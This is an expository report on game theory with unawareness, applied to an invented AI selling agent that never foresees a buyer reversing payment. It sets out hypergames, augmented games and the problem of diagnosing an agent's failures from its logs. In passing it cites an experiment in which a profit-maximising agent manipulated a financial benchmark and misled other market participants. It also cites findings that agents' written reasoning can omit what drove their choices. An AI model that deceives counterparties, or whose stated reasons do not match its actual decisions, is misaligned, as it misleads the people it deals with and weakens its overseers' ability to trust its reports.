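# Games with unawareness as a model of AI agents facing opponent moves their designers did not foresee

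## Games in which a player does not know every move

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Harsanyi's Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information* (1995), describes it as a theory of how rational people choose their moves based on the countermoves they expect. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it systematic form in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Most work since then has assumed that every player knows which moves exist. Games with unawareness are the branch of the theory that drops this assumption.

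Unawareness here means a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information, as the economist Burkhard Schipper defines it in *Awareness* (2014). Someone who wonders whether a cheque will bounce lacks information, but someone who has never heard of a cheque bouncing is unaware of the possibility and so cannot wonder about it.

### A small trade, and the parts of a game

The following example is invented, and the report reuses its numbers throughout. A company deploys an AI agent to sell ten identical items, each worth $4 to the company. A buyer has $30 to spend and values each item at $8. The agent can sell through escrow at $5 an item, with a third party holding the money until the goods arrive, or ship on invoice at $6 an item. After an invoice shipment, the buyer either pays, or takes the goods and reverses the payment, much as a cardholder can dispute a charge.

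The buyer orders as many items as $30 will cover. Unsold items keep their value to the company, so only the traded ones affect anybody's gain:

| Course of play | Items traded | Seller's gain ($) | Buyer's gain ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | 30 / 5 = 6 | 6 × (5 − 4) = 6 | 6 × (8 − 5) = 18 |
| Invoice, buyer pays | 30 / 6 = 5 | 5 × (6 − 4) = 10 | 5 × (8 − 6) = 10 |
| Invoice, buyer reverses | 30 / 6 = 5 | 5 × (0 − 4) = −20 | 5 × (8 − 0) = 40 |

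The reversal moves $30 from one side to the other, but the two gains add up to $20 whether or not the buyer pays.

Game theorists draw such a situation as a tree. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the statistician Leandro Rêgo list the tree's parts in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), and the trade has nearly all of them. The *players* are the seller and the buyer. Many games add "nature", a dummy player that moves at random with stated probabilities. The *moves* are escrow, ship, pay and reverse. A *history* is any sequence of moves from the start, including the empty sequence before anyone has acted, and a history that ends the game is a *run*. The trade has three runs, one for each row of the table. A *payoff* function gives each player a number for each run.

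The remaining part is the *information set*, a group of histories that a player cannot tell apart when its turn comes. In the trade, every information set holds a single history, because the buyer sees which arrangement the seller has chosen. If the buyer had secretly decided whether to pay or reverse before the seller chose, the seller's information set would hold two histories, and the seller would have to make the same choice in both.

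A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do at each of its information sets, including those that play may never reach. A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy would give that player a higher payoff against the other players' strategies. The players' strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the others.

Escrow combined with a plan to reverse is the only pair of plans in which neither side can do better by switching. If the seller ships and the buyer plans to pay, the buyer does better by reversing, for 40 instead of 10. If the seller ships and the buyer plans to reverse, the seller does better with escrow, for 6 instead of −20. If the seller uses escrow and the buyer plans to pay, the seller does better by shipping, for 10 instead of 6. If the buyer can randomise between paying and reversing, there are more equilibria, but the seller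 chooses escrow in all of them. A seller who knows all the moves therefore chooses escrow and gets 6.

### The same seller without one of the moves

That reasoning used the whole game tree. Standard theory also assumes that the tree is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Now suppose that the seller has never considered that a buyer might reverse a payment. Its tree has two runs, escrow for 6 and a paid invoice for 10, so it ships. Shipping is the best response within that smaller tree, and a seller with ten times the computing power would ship too. But the buyer is playing the *underlying game*, which includes every move actually available and therefore has a third run. The buyer reverses the payment, and the seller loses 20, which leaves it 26 worse off than under escrow.

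The buyer gets 40, whereas a fully aware seller would have held it to 18, so the buyer has a reason not to mention reversals until the goods have left the warehouse. In Halpern and Rêgo's examples, too, one side often benefits from the other's unawareness, as with unscrupulous companies that count on customers not realising they can complain, or an army with a technology that its enemy has not imagined.

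A move that a player does not know about can also be one that would help that player. In Halpern and Rêgo's opening example, player A can stop at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn to B, who then has two moves. The first gives A 0 and B 2, and the second gives A 2 and B 3. If A does not know that the second move exists, A compares 1 with 0 and stops. Both players then get less than they could have had, even though neither has cheated the other. Unlike the seller in the trade, which loses money it already had, A misses a gain that it never finds out about.

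### Why the theory of incomplete information does not cover this

Game theorists have long had a method for players who are unsure what game they are in. Without it, a seller who does not know the buyer's payoffs has to guess at them, then guess what the buyer guesses about the seller's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by starting the game with a lottery that assigns each player a "type", which fixes that player's payoffs and information. Each player sees only its own type, but everybody knows the odds of the draw. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about an earlier chance move in a game whose rules everybody knows, which game theorists can analyze with ordinary tools.

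In the trade, this works well for a seller who is merely in doubt. Suppose there are two types of buyer. An opportunist gains 40 by reversing, while an honest buyer would feel so guilty about reversing that they prefer the 10 they get by paying. If the seller thinks that a fraction p of buyers are opportunists, it expects shipping to bring 10(1 − p) − 20p on average, or 10 − 30p. That beats the 6 from escrow whenever p is below 2/15, about 13 per cent. A seller who puts p at 5 per cent expects 8.5 on average from shipping, so shipping is a sensible gamble even though it sometimes loses 20.

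The unaware seller has no p. Harsanyi handled players who are unsure which strategies are available by treating an unavailable strategy as one that is available but so ruinous that its owner would never use it. The modeller first collects, for each player, every strategy that anyone in the game thinks that player might have, and then assumes that all the players know the resulting set. Harsanyi writes that "we lose no generality" by this, and he is right for players who are only in doubt. But the method fails for an unaware player. The buyer has thought of reversal, so it goes into the set, and the seller is then assumed to know about it. The model therefore can't represent a seller who is surprised by reversal.

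An unaware seller behaves as if p were zero, so setting p = 0 gives the right shipping decision, but it misdescribes what the seller believes. A seller with p = 0 is certain that no buyer will reverse a payment, and understands the idea of a reversal as well as a seller with p = 0.5 does. Schipper lists symmetry among the usual properties of awareness, meaning that anyone who can think about a proposition can also think about its negation. The seller in the example has never considered whether payments can be reversed, so it is not certain that they are final.

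The difference starts to matter once something suggests that a payment could be reversed, such as a buyer's message mentioning a disputed charge. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, a probability of zero always stays at zero. A seller who has only just learned that reversals exist is not bound by this, and could assign them a probability of 1 per cent or 60 per cent.

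Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that, under fairly mild conditions, no use of the standard tools can represent that seller. Their theorem concerns models built on a single list of possible states of the world, where an agent's knowledge depends on which of those states it can rule out. The proof, as Schipper presents it, is short, and the seller can serve as the example. Suppose the seller is unaware of reversals, and call this fact U.

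- Someone unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it. So the seller is unaware of U.
- Someone unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it. So the seller does not know that it does not know U.
- Nobody can know, of one particular thing, that they are unaware of it. So "the seller does not know U" is true in every state on the list.
- In these models an agent knows whatever is true in every state. So the seller does know that it does not know U, which contradicts the second step.

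Therefore, no agent in such a model is ever unaware of anything. The premise to give up is the last one. To know everything that holds throughout the list, an agent must be able to think in the full vocabulary the modeller used to write it, and an unaware agent lacks some of that vocabulary. The solution is to let some players have poorer descriptions of the situation than others.

### Where the idea came from

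Analysts of real conflicts had reached a similar solution two decades earlier, without the logic. Peter Bennett introduced the *hypergame* in 1977. In a hypergame each player has its own "perceptual game", whose list of players, options and preferences may differ from those of the other players. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, illustrate it with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know about scissors. Under the usual scoring that player should always choose paper, which as far as it knows beats rock and at worst ties, and an opponent who knows all three moves will win every round by playing scissors. Bennett called such an outcome "strategic surprise". He and Malcolm Dando applied the method to the fall of France in 1940, and Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, applied it to a case from the oil shipping business.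 Both studies were made after the event, and Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergames were not designed for software agents that act and react in real time.

The other root is a problem in computer science. Standard logics of knowledge assume that every agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) offered several logics without this assumption. In one of them, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. This approach separates what an agent's information implies from what the agent explicitly knows, which also requires awareness.

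Research on unawareness extended to games in the 2000s. From 2004 on, Yossi Feinberg described a game through chains of viewpoints, starting with how one player sees the game, then how that player thinks a second player sees it, and so on. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In each round, each of the two players does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. Standard theory predicts defection throughout, but Feinberg showed that a slight suspicion that the other player has never thought of defecting can be enough to bring about cooperation. In a paper first presented in 2006, Halpern and Rêgo replaced the chains with a collection of game trees and a rule specifying which tree each player takes to be real at each point. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper built a parallel framework, in which a player at a node of one tree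 may see the whole situation as a smaller tree.

The frameworks differ more in their formal details than in their idea of unawareness. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) counts all the main ones as consistent with the kind of awareness that Fagin and Halpern's logic can express, in which a player who is aware of some basic facts is aware of everything one can say with them. Economists have used such games to study what insurers disclose before a contract and what politicians raise in a campaign. The foundations are still being worked out, however. The same paper examines how far Kuhn's 1953 theorem about randomised strategies still holds when a player cannot randomise over strategies it has not thought of.

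### Agents that deal with strangers

An AI agent that trades on a company's behalf is in a similar position to the human insurers and politicians in those applications, and some development practices make the problem worse. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will meet one another in use. Agents with different owners may never have trained together, may have few or no past dealings to learn from, and can have good reason to deceive each other.

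Testing in isolation is defensible for some games. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A designer can therefore perfect the strategy without knowing who the opponent will be. Trade is not a game of this kind, and even in games that are, the guarantee covers only the moves that the designer included.

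The report does not list unawareness separately among its seven risk factors. The closest is information asymmetry, and the standard example is a used car whose seller knows its condition better than the buyer does. The buyer knows they lack this information, so they can hire an inspector or walk away, whereas the selling agent in the invented trade does not know there is anything to inspect.

An agent learns what a counterparty can do from its training, its instructions and its tools, so it can be unaware of a move because its designers did not think of it. It need not be, since a model trained on a large part of the internet may well have come across tricks that its designers never heard of. The counterparty's possible moves are also open-ended. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which an agent trained to maximise its profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark,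 which misled the other participants about the state of the market. A designer who had listed a trader's moves as "buy", "sell" and "wait" would have left out manipulating the benchmark.

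## Was the move unforeseen, judged unlikely, or seen and mishandled?

When the selling agent ships on invoice and the buyer reverses the payment, the accounts show a $20 loss but not its cause. The seller may have been unaware that payments could be reversed, but the same loss could have happened in at least three other ways.

| What went wrong | The seller when it ships | What would point to this |
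|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Its view of the game has two runs, and shipping looks like the better one | It never mentions reversals, and treats final and reversible payments alike |
| Judged unlikely | It puts the chance of a reversal at 5 per cent, and expects 8.5 from shipping against 6 from escrow | It changes course when the odds change, and would pay up to $1.50 to insure a $30 payment |
| Not worked out | It knows that buyers can dispute payments and that shipped goods do not come back, but never puts the two together | More computing time changes its decision without any new facts |
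| Mishandled | It expects this buyer to reverse, and ships anyway | Its own estimate, written down before the sale, favours escrow |

The theory of unawareness is designed for the case where the seller did not foresee the move. A seller that misjudges the odds can be modeled in an ordinary Harsanyi game and needs a better estimate of the probability p. A seller that has just written a note about reversals is already aware of them, so telling it about them does not help.

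Halpern and Rêgo also allow a wider sense of "unaware", in which a player is unaware of whatever it cannot compute. A chess player knows how every piece moves but cannot see all the consequences. Similarly, strong Go programs have lost to sequences of legal moves whose consequences they evaluated incorrectly. Distinguishing this limit from a missing move helps with diagnosis, because more computing power may be all that a seller with the full game tree needs, but it won't help a seller whose tree lacks the reversal.

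### What an agent's records can show

An analyst can start with whatever the agent wrote before shipping. If the agent mentioned reversals, it was not unaware of them. If it also gave a probability, the analyst can compare that with the break-even value of 2/15, about 13 per cent. Shipping is consistent with an estimate of 5 per cent but not with one of 50 per cent. A single loss doesn't show that an estimate of 5 per cent was wrong, though thirty reversals in a hundred similar sales would.

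A log with no mention of reversals is weaker evidence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They cut its written reasoning short at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preference had typically settled about halfway through the text. Where the model also stated a decision in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (word fragments). So a seller may leave out of its notes something that influenced its choice, or write down a reason that came after the choice.

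The same experiment contains small examples of mishandling. In three failures that the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way. The researchers also used the model's internal activity and past choices to estimate its beliefs about its situation and its preferences among outcomes. From these estimates, they calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Extra thinking therefore helps with mishandling as well as with unfinished calculation, so an improvement after extra thinking does not show which of the two caused the failure.

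A more direct method is to ask the agent what it knows. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested the reasoning model GPT-6.1 and seventeen fast systems that pick an action from a supplied list without writing out any reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked what to do next and, separately, a few factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or whether a policy allowed a certain step. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question about the situation correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases. GPT-6.1 made the fewest mistakes, and its figure was 85 per cent.

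That is a reason not to blame every bad decision on something the agent failed to notice. But it does not show that unawareness is rare, because the researchers listed every available action, so no system could miss one by failing to think of it.

A correct factual answer also doesn't always settle what to do. By Li and colleagues' criterion, an analyst can use the questions to show that a system decided badly only if one action is right in every situation that fits the correct answers. "Can this buyer reverse the payment?" doesn't meet that criterion, because the answer is yes both when p is 5 per cent and the seller should ship, and when p is 20 per cent and it should use escrow. The analyst would also have to ask the system about the odds, and its estimate might be poor. Calibration error, the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, ranged from 2.6 to 26.6 per cent in the tests.

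When the facts did determine the action, models often had trouble combining them. Some models could read every fact from the record and choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both. Code that combined the models' own answers picked the right action at least 96 per cent of the time. Such code might be enough to help a seller that knows about disputes and about unrecoverable goods but never connects the two.

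### Telling unawareness from a probability of zero

A seller that is certain no buyer will reverse leaves much the same record as one that has never thought of it. Both ship, and neither buys insurance. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, gives a test that separates them, using a possible lawsuit against a company that is up for sale. It carries over to the trade with three versions of the invoice contract:

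- The seller bears the loss if the buyer reverses, so it expects 10 − 30p.
- A payment company bears the loss, so the seller gets 10 in any event.
- The payment company bears the loss, but the seller pays it $1 if the buyer does not reverse, so the seller expects 10 − (1 − p), or 9 + p.

The first two are worth the same only if p is 0, and the last two only if p is 1, so no probability makes a seller indifferent between all three. An unaware seller is indifferent because it doesn't notice the clauses about reversal and sees all three as the same sale, with a gain of 10. In Schipper's general result, someone who gives an event zero probability ignores what would happen if it occurred but still cares what happens if it does not, while someone unaware of the event ignores both and has no defined probability for it.

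Schipper acknowledges that the test has a flaw, which is that reading a clause about reversals can make the reader aware of them, in which case the choice reveals little about what they had in mind before. This is a particular problem with a language model, which processes the whole contract where a busy person might skim it.

A surprising message can point to a missing possibility without naming it. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) gives an example in which a decision maker chooses between two policies on the advice of an expert who has seen which of two conditions holds. Each player loses 1 if the policy does not fit the condition, and the expert loses another 10 for misreporting the condition. The decision maker expects the first condition, but the expert reports the second.

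A decision maker who had given the second condition zero probability can make sense of this. She reasons that the expert would not pay 10 to mislead someone with the same interests, so the second condition must hold after all, and she switches policy. She is free to form this new belief because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, so it is undefined for a report she was certain would never come. A decision maker who has never conceived of the second condition can only conclude that the expert has behaved irrationally, and she keeps the first policy.

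For the seller, the message could come from the company's warehouse agent, which refuses to release goods to this buyer without escrow. A seller that had ruled out reversals could work out why, while one unaware of them would suspect a malfunction. The result still needs careful interpretation. Heifetz and colleagues point out that a surprised person may invent a wrong explanation, such as that the expert's interests oppose hers. An agent trained to be cooperative might also switch to escrow without knowing why.

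### Why one list of states is not enough

The theorem that rules out the unaware seller in standard models comes from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. To put its short proof in symbols, let Ω be the set of all states of the world, and let an event E be a set of states, such as those in which the buyer reverses. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". The theorem rests on three axioms about unawareness:

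- AU introspection (the agent is unaware of its own unawareness): U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))
- Plausibility (it knows neither E nor its own ignorance of E): U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)
- KU introspection (it never knows which event it is unaware of): K(U(E)) = ∅

Standard models add necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, the assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Taken in that order, the three axioms and necessitation give:

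U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The set of states in which the agent is unaware of E turns out to be empty, whatever E is.

Dropping necessitation does not fix the standard model. Dekel and colleagues show that if we assume instead that an agent who knows one thing also knows whatever follows from it, then an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing. A seller unaware of reversals, for example, would not know its own prices. If we assume only that an agent knows trivial truths about the things it is aware of, such as that a sale is a sale, then an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

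They trace the problem to the way these models use states to represent both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If an agent has never thought of reversals, "the buyer reverses" should be neither true nor false in any state it considers possible.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) separates the two jobs by using several lists of states, ordered by how much their vocabulary can express. In the trade, the richer list might describe each sale by whether the goods arrive intact and whether the buyer reverses, which makes four states. The poorer list mentions only the goods and has two states. Deleting the words about reversal turns each state on the richer list into its counterpart on the poorer one. Suppose the goods arrive intact and the buyer reverses. The seller considers both states on the poorer list possible, so it is uncertain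 whether the goods arrive intact and has no belief about reversals.

The proof now fails at its third step because the statement "the seller does not know that it is unaware of reversals" holds only in states whose vocabulary includes reversals. The seller can still know every trivial truth it can express, but it cannot express this one.

The lists can also describe what each party thinks the other has in mind. *Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) compares models using an example in which a firm's shares are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's item, and each correctly believes that the other hasn't thought of theirs. Each therefore pictures the other as using a list that contains neither item. A model of the trade needs to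 represent these beliefs, because the buyer's plan depends on knowing what the seller has missed.

Some researchers disagree that the single list must be abandoned. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the 1998 proof imposes its axioms in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what an agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model with genuine unawareness to prove that the contradiction disappears if the axioms have to hold only in states that represent real situations. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues for revising necessitation instead.

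Fritz and Lederman's objection to the proof is sound, but their solution is awkward for games. By their own argument, the seller must treat as possible some state in which it knows it is unaware of reversals. That may be harmless in a model that only has to predict behaviour. But an analyst who wants to write down the game the seller believes it is playing is better off with a description that omits reversals.

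### Whose awareness, and in what sense

Halpern and Rêgo give each player an awareness level at each of its decision points. This level is the set of courses of play the player is aware of there, and it can grow as the game goes on. In the trade, the deployed agent chooses between escrow and invoice, so the model must specify the agent's awareness. The designers' oversights matter because they may explain what the agent overlooks.

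An agent and its designers may be aware of different moves. A language model may have read about tricks that its designers never heard of. Designers who thought of payment reversals may give the agent a rule to use escrow with every new buyer, and the rule protects the agent even if it doesn't know that payments can be reversed. The owner's accounts department may also deal with reversals every week without anyone telling the agent. The owner's awareness matters in the game only if the owner has a move, such as approving each shipment. To explain why the company deployed the agent without an escrow rule, an analyst would need a larger game in which the designers move first.

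Awareness is harder to define for a language model. A model may explain in detail how a buyer can reverse a payment when asked, yet never consider the possibility during a sale. Dekel and colleagues make a related point about people in a footnote. They call a doctor of fifty years earlier unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, so the question itself would have changed what she was aware of. An analyst can at least put the question to a separate copy of the model, as Li and colleagues in effect did by keeping each question out of the input for the other questions. The answer shows what the model can conceive of when prompted, which may be far more than it considers unprompted.

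Fritz and Lederman distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to think about it, and being able to process it. Their example of inattention is Inspector Gregory, who has the concepts he needs but doesn't consider that the dog did nothing in the night until Sherlock Holmes points it out. A language model that can explain reversals but overlooks them while trading is inattentive in the same way, whereas a simple trading program whose code contains only "ship" and "pay" lacks the concept altogether. Extra thinking time might lead the language model to consider reversals, but it wouldn't help the program.

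The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers similar explanations for the gap between what models can say about other people's beliefs and how they act on them. The ability may be missing, it may go unused until someone asks, or it may not affect which action the model chooses. To test which is right, the book proposes altering a model's internal representation of beliefs while it plays a game that requires them, without asking it about them. Okcu and colleagues edited internal representations in their grid experiment and gained only limited control over the model's moves, even though they could read information about the key and the door from the same kind of internal activity with high accuracy.

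In the game, a player should count as aware of a run only if it considers that run when choosing. A run that it could describe on request but leaves out of the comparison has no effect on its best response. An analyst who credited the seller with everything it could recite would predict escrow, but the seller would ship. Schipper takes the same view of people, because economists are interested in knowledge that can guide decisions. He compares knowledge without awareness to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity while being unaware of it.

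"Acts on it" is too strict a definition because it would count every mishandled reversal as unforeseen. A seller is aware of the possibility if it considers it when comparing escrow with invoice, even if it then chooses badly. One way to check is to change only the payment method, keeping any mention of reversals the same. A seller that takes reversals into account should be more willing to ship against a final bank transfer than against a card payment, which can be reversed. That difference would be good evidence of awareness, but its absence would be ambiguous, because a system can understand something and still not act on it. When Li and colleagues changed the stated rules of a task, the systems read the changes correctly but acted on them in only 22 to 72 per cent of cases.

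Asking the model about reversals still helps in choosing a repair. If it can explain them, a line in its instructions may be enough to make it consider them during a sale. Otherwise, someone has to supply the idea first.

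## Writing down the real game and each player's view of it

Once the evidence shows that the selling agent never considered a reversal, an analyst modeling the trade can't simply delete the reversal from the game tree. That would also take the move away from the buyer, and the model would predict a gain of 10 for a seller that actually loses 20.

### Why deleting the move gives the wrong answer

Deletion looks safer when the unaware player is the one who would make the move, since nobody can choose an option they have never thought of. Heifetz and colleagues show that it can go wrong even then. In their example two people, here called Rosa and Carl, each choose a concert without seeing the other's choice. Rosa's payoff comes first in each cell:

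| | Carl: Bach | Carl: Stravinsky | Carl: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Rosa: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Rosa: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Mozart is Carl's best choice whatever Rosa does, so he will go if he can. Rosa's best response is then to join him, which gives her a payoff of 2.

Suppose first that the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and Carl can get there only if Rosa gives him her car. If she keeps the car, she passes up a payoff of 2. Carl can infer that she is hoping for more, which she can get only if they both go to Bach. He therefore goes to Bach, and Rosa, who can predict this, keeps the car and gets 3.

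Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town but Carl has never heard of it, and Rosa can tell him or keep quiet. If she keeps quiet, he faces the same two concerts with the same payoffs as when he had no car. But he doesn't know that she has passed up anything, so he can't infer her plans and might go to either concert. If Rosa thinks he will choose Bach with probability q, keeping quiet and going to Bach earns her 3q on average. That beats the 2 she gets by telling him only if q is above 2/3.

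An analyst who deleted Mozart from Carl's options would draw the same tree in both cases and wrongly predict that Carl always goes to Bach. The model has to keep the Mozart move in the real game and separately record which options Carl believes he has.

### Recording what each player is aware of

Halpern and Rêgo begin with the underlying game, Γ. In the trade example, its runs are ⟨escrow⟩, ⟨ship, pay⟩ and ⟨ship, reverse⟩. Angle brackets enclose a history, and ⟨⟩ stands for the start.

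An *augmented game* is a game tree with an awareness function A. For every history h at which player i moves, Aᵢ(h) is that player's awareness level. For the unaware seller, A(⟨⟩) contains ⟨escrow⟩ and ⟨ship, pay⟩, while for the buyer, A(⟨ship⟩) contains all three runs.

The function gives an awareness level for each decision point because moves can change what people are aware of. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) gives the example of a baker due to deliver to a coffee shop on Monday. The shop's owner notices roadworks that give the delivery an even chance of failing, and is sure the baker is unaware of them. Their contract lets the baker deliver on Tuesday for the full price if something unforeseen causes a delay. If the owner phones to warn the baker, the baker will use that clause, and the owner's payoff will be −2. If the owner says nothing, the baker sets out on Monday and the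 owner gets 2 or −2 with equal probability, so silence is better on average. In an augmented game, the baker becomes aware of the roadworks only if the owner phones.

An augmented game can also contain extra moves by nature that determine how much a player is aware of. These moves don't affect payoffs, which depend only on the moves from the underlying game.

Halpern and Rêgo require that awareness never shrinks, so a player who has thought of reversals at one turn is still aware of them at its next. This is part of a wider assumption of perfect recall, which they concede is less reasonable in long games. It is also doubtful for language models, because a model that loses the early part of a long negotiation from its context may lose a possibility that it raised itself. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an analysis of a competition between language-model agents, reports agents similarly losing track of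 events. In 45 cases in a game called Secret Mafia, agents tried to protect players who were already out.

### The game each player believes it is playing

A single augmented game is not enough, because an unaware player acts on a smaller tree. The full description is a triple, Γ* = (G, Γᵐ, F):

- G is a set of augmented games.
- Γᵐ is the modeller's game, the member of G that describes what really happens.
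- F takes a game in G and a history in it at which some player moves. It returns the game which that player believes to be the true one, and the information set at which the player thinks it is.

F has to include the subjective games as well as the modeller's game, because players also have beliefs about one another's views. In an example from Feinberg, Alice and Bob each have three moves, and both know all of them. The game's only equilibrium gives each player 2. But Alice wrongly thinks that Bob has never heard of her third move. The smaller game without that move has an equilibrium that gives each player 3, the best outcome for both. Alice expects Bob to play his part in that equilibrium, so she plans to use her third move to get 4. Bob foresees this and plays his best response to the third move, so Alice gets 0 and he gets 1. A list of the moves each player knows would not reveal Alice's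 mistake, but F records it by assigning the smaller game to Bob as Alice imagines him.

Halpern and Rêgo place several conditions on the triple. The modeller's game must include every player and every move, with the right probabilities for nature's moves. The players' own games need not have those probabilities right, since someone who has only just learned of a chance event has no reason to know its odds. The main conditions on F are, in plain words:

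- The game a player believes in contains exactly the courses of play that the player is aware of.
- Players do not attribute to others any awareness of moves that they are unaware of themselves. A seller that has never thought of reversals cannot suspect the buyer of planning one.
- Within the game that a player believes in, the player goes on believing in that game. The seller does not expect its own view to change.
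- A player's view of the game changes only when its awareness grows. A strange message may help the seller to judge where it is in its own game, but the game stays the same unless the message brings a new possibility to mind.
- A player can explain how play got to its turn by moves that the others, as it sees them, were aware of.

The remaining conditions keep the players' memories and the signals they receive consistent from one tree to another. Together, the conditions assume that the players agree on the payoffs, the order of turns and the signals, as far as their awareness extends. Halpern and Rêgo also show how to drop this assumption, so that a player's idea of the game may differ greatly from the real one, although the modeller's game still has to be correct.

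### The trade written out in full

The trade needs two augmented games, the modeller's game Γᵐ and a smaller game Γˢ:

| Game | Runs in its tree | Seller is aware of | Buyer is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γᵐ | escrow; ship, pay; ship, reverse | escrow; ship, pay | all three runs |
| Γˢ | escrow; ship, pay | both runs | both runs |

The payoffs are those of the original trade. F has one entry for each decision point:

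| Decision point | Who moves | Game it believes in | Where it thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γᵐ, start | Seller | Γˢ | Start |
| Γᵐ, after shipping | Buyer | Γᵐ | After shipping |
| Γˢ, start | Seller | Γˢ | Start |
| Γˢ, after shipping | Buyer | Γˢ | After shipping |

The top row shows the seller's only mistake, which is to believe at the start of Γᵐ that it is at the start of Γˢ. The bottom row describes the buyer the seller imagines, whose only possible move is to pay. To find out what actually happens, the analyst follows the tree of Γᵐ, using the move the seller would make in Γˢ and the move the buyer would make in Γᵐ.

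Because the buyer believes the game is Γᵐ, this version assumes that the buyer knows the seller is unaware. A buyer who assumes that every seller knows about reversals would need a third game, with the same tree as Γᵐ but with both players aware of everything, and the second row would point to that game. The buyer is aware of the same three runs either way. Halpern and Rêgo deliberately allow two players with the same awareness level to believe in different games, and they criticise Feinberg's earlier work on game trees for ruling this out. The difference has no effect in the trade because the buyer moves last, but it would matter if the buyer had to decide beforehand whether to mention disputed charges.

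### A seller that doubts what the buyer knows

Now suppose that the seller knows about reversals but isn't sure that the buyer does. The buyer does in fact know, so in the new modeller's game both players are aware of all three runs. The seller believes in a different game, Γᵈ, in which nature first makes the buyer unaware of reversals with probability r or aware of them with probability 1 − r. The seller then chooses between escrow and shipping as before, without seeing nature's move.

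| Decision point | Who moves | Game it believes in | Where it thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γᵐ, start | Seller | Γᵈ | After nature's move, without knowing the result |
| Γᵐ, after shipping | Buyer | Γᵐ | After shipping |
| Γᵈ, after nature's move | Seller | Γᵈ | After nature's move, without knowing the result |
| Γᵈ, "aware", after shipping | Buyer | Γᵐ | After shipping |
| Γᵈ, "unaware", after shipping | Buyer | Γˢ | After shipping |

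The two entries for Γˢ are the same as before. In the first version, Γˢ was the real seller's view, and here it is the view that the seller thinks the buyer may have. The tree of Γᵈ includes a reversal even where the buyer is unaware of it, because the seller knows that a reversal is possible. But the unaware buyer chooses from the moves in Γˢ, and so can only pay.

The opening move by nature leaves room for doubt, even though F gives just one game for each decision point. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, raise the worry that their own definition rules such doubt out. The opening move is Harsanyi's lottery over types again, and it works because the seller can conceive of both kinds of buyer.

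The buyer may also wonder whether the seller wonders about the buyer, and so on. Each layer of doubt adds games to G, which can become infinite. Halpern and Rêgo leave open how many layers an analyst needs. They cite results showing that in some coordination problems, stopping at any finite layer changes the answer, while in other games the effect of each further layer shrinks exponentially.

### The same game as a forest of trees

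Heifetz and colleagues represent the same facts with fewer parts. They start with one tree of physical moves and make smaller trees by cutting branches off it. Each smaller tree contains copies of the points that remain. Each player has an information set at each of its decision points, and this set may lie in a smaller tree than the point itself.

The first version of the trade has two trees, one with three runs and one with two. The seller's information set at the start of the larger tree is the start of the smaller tree, and a diagram shows this as an arrow from the larger tree to the smaller. The buyer's information set after shipping stays in the larger tree. The arrow replaces both the awareness function and F, because the tree it leads to contains exactly what the player is aware of.

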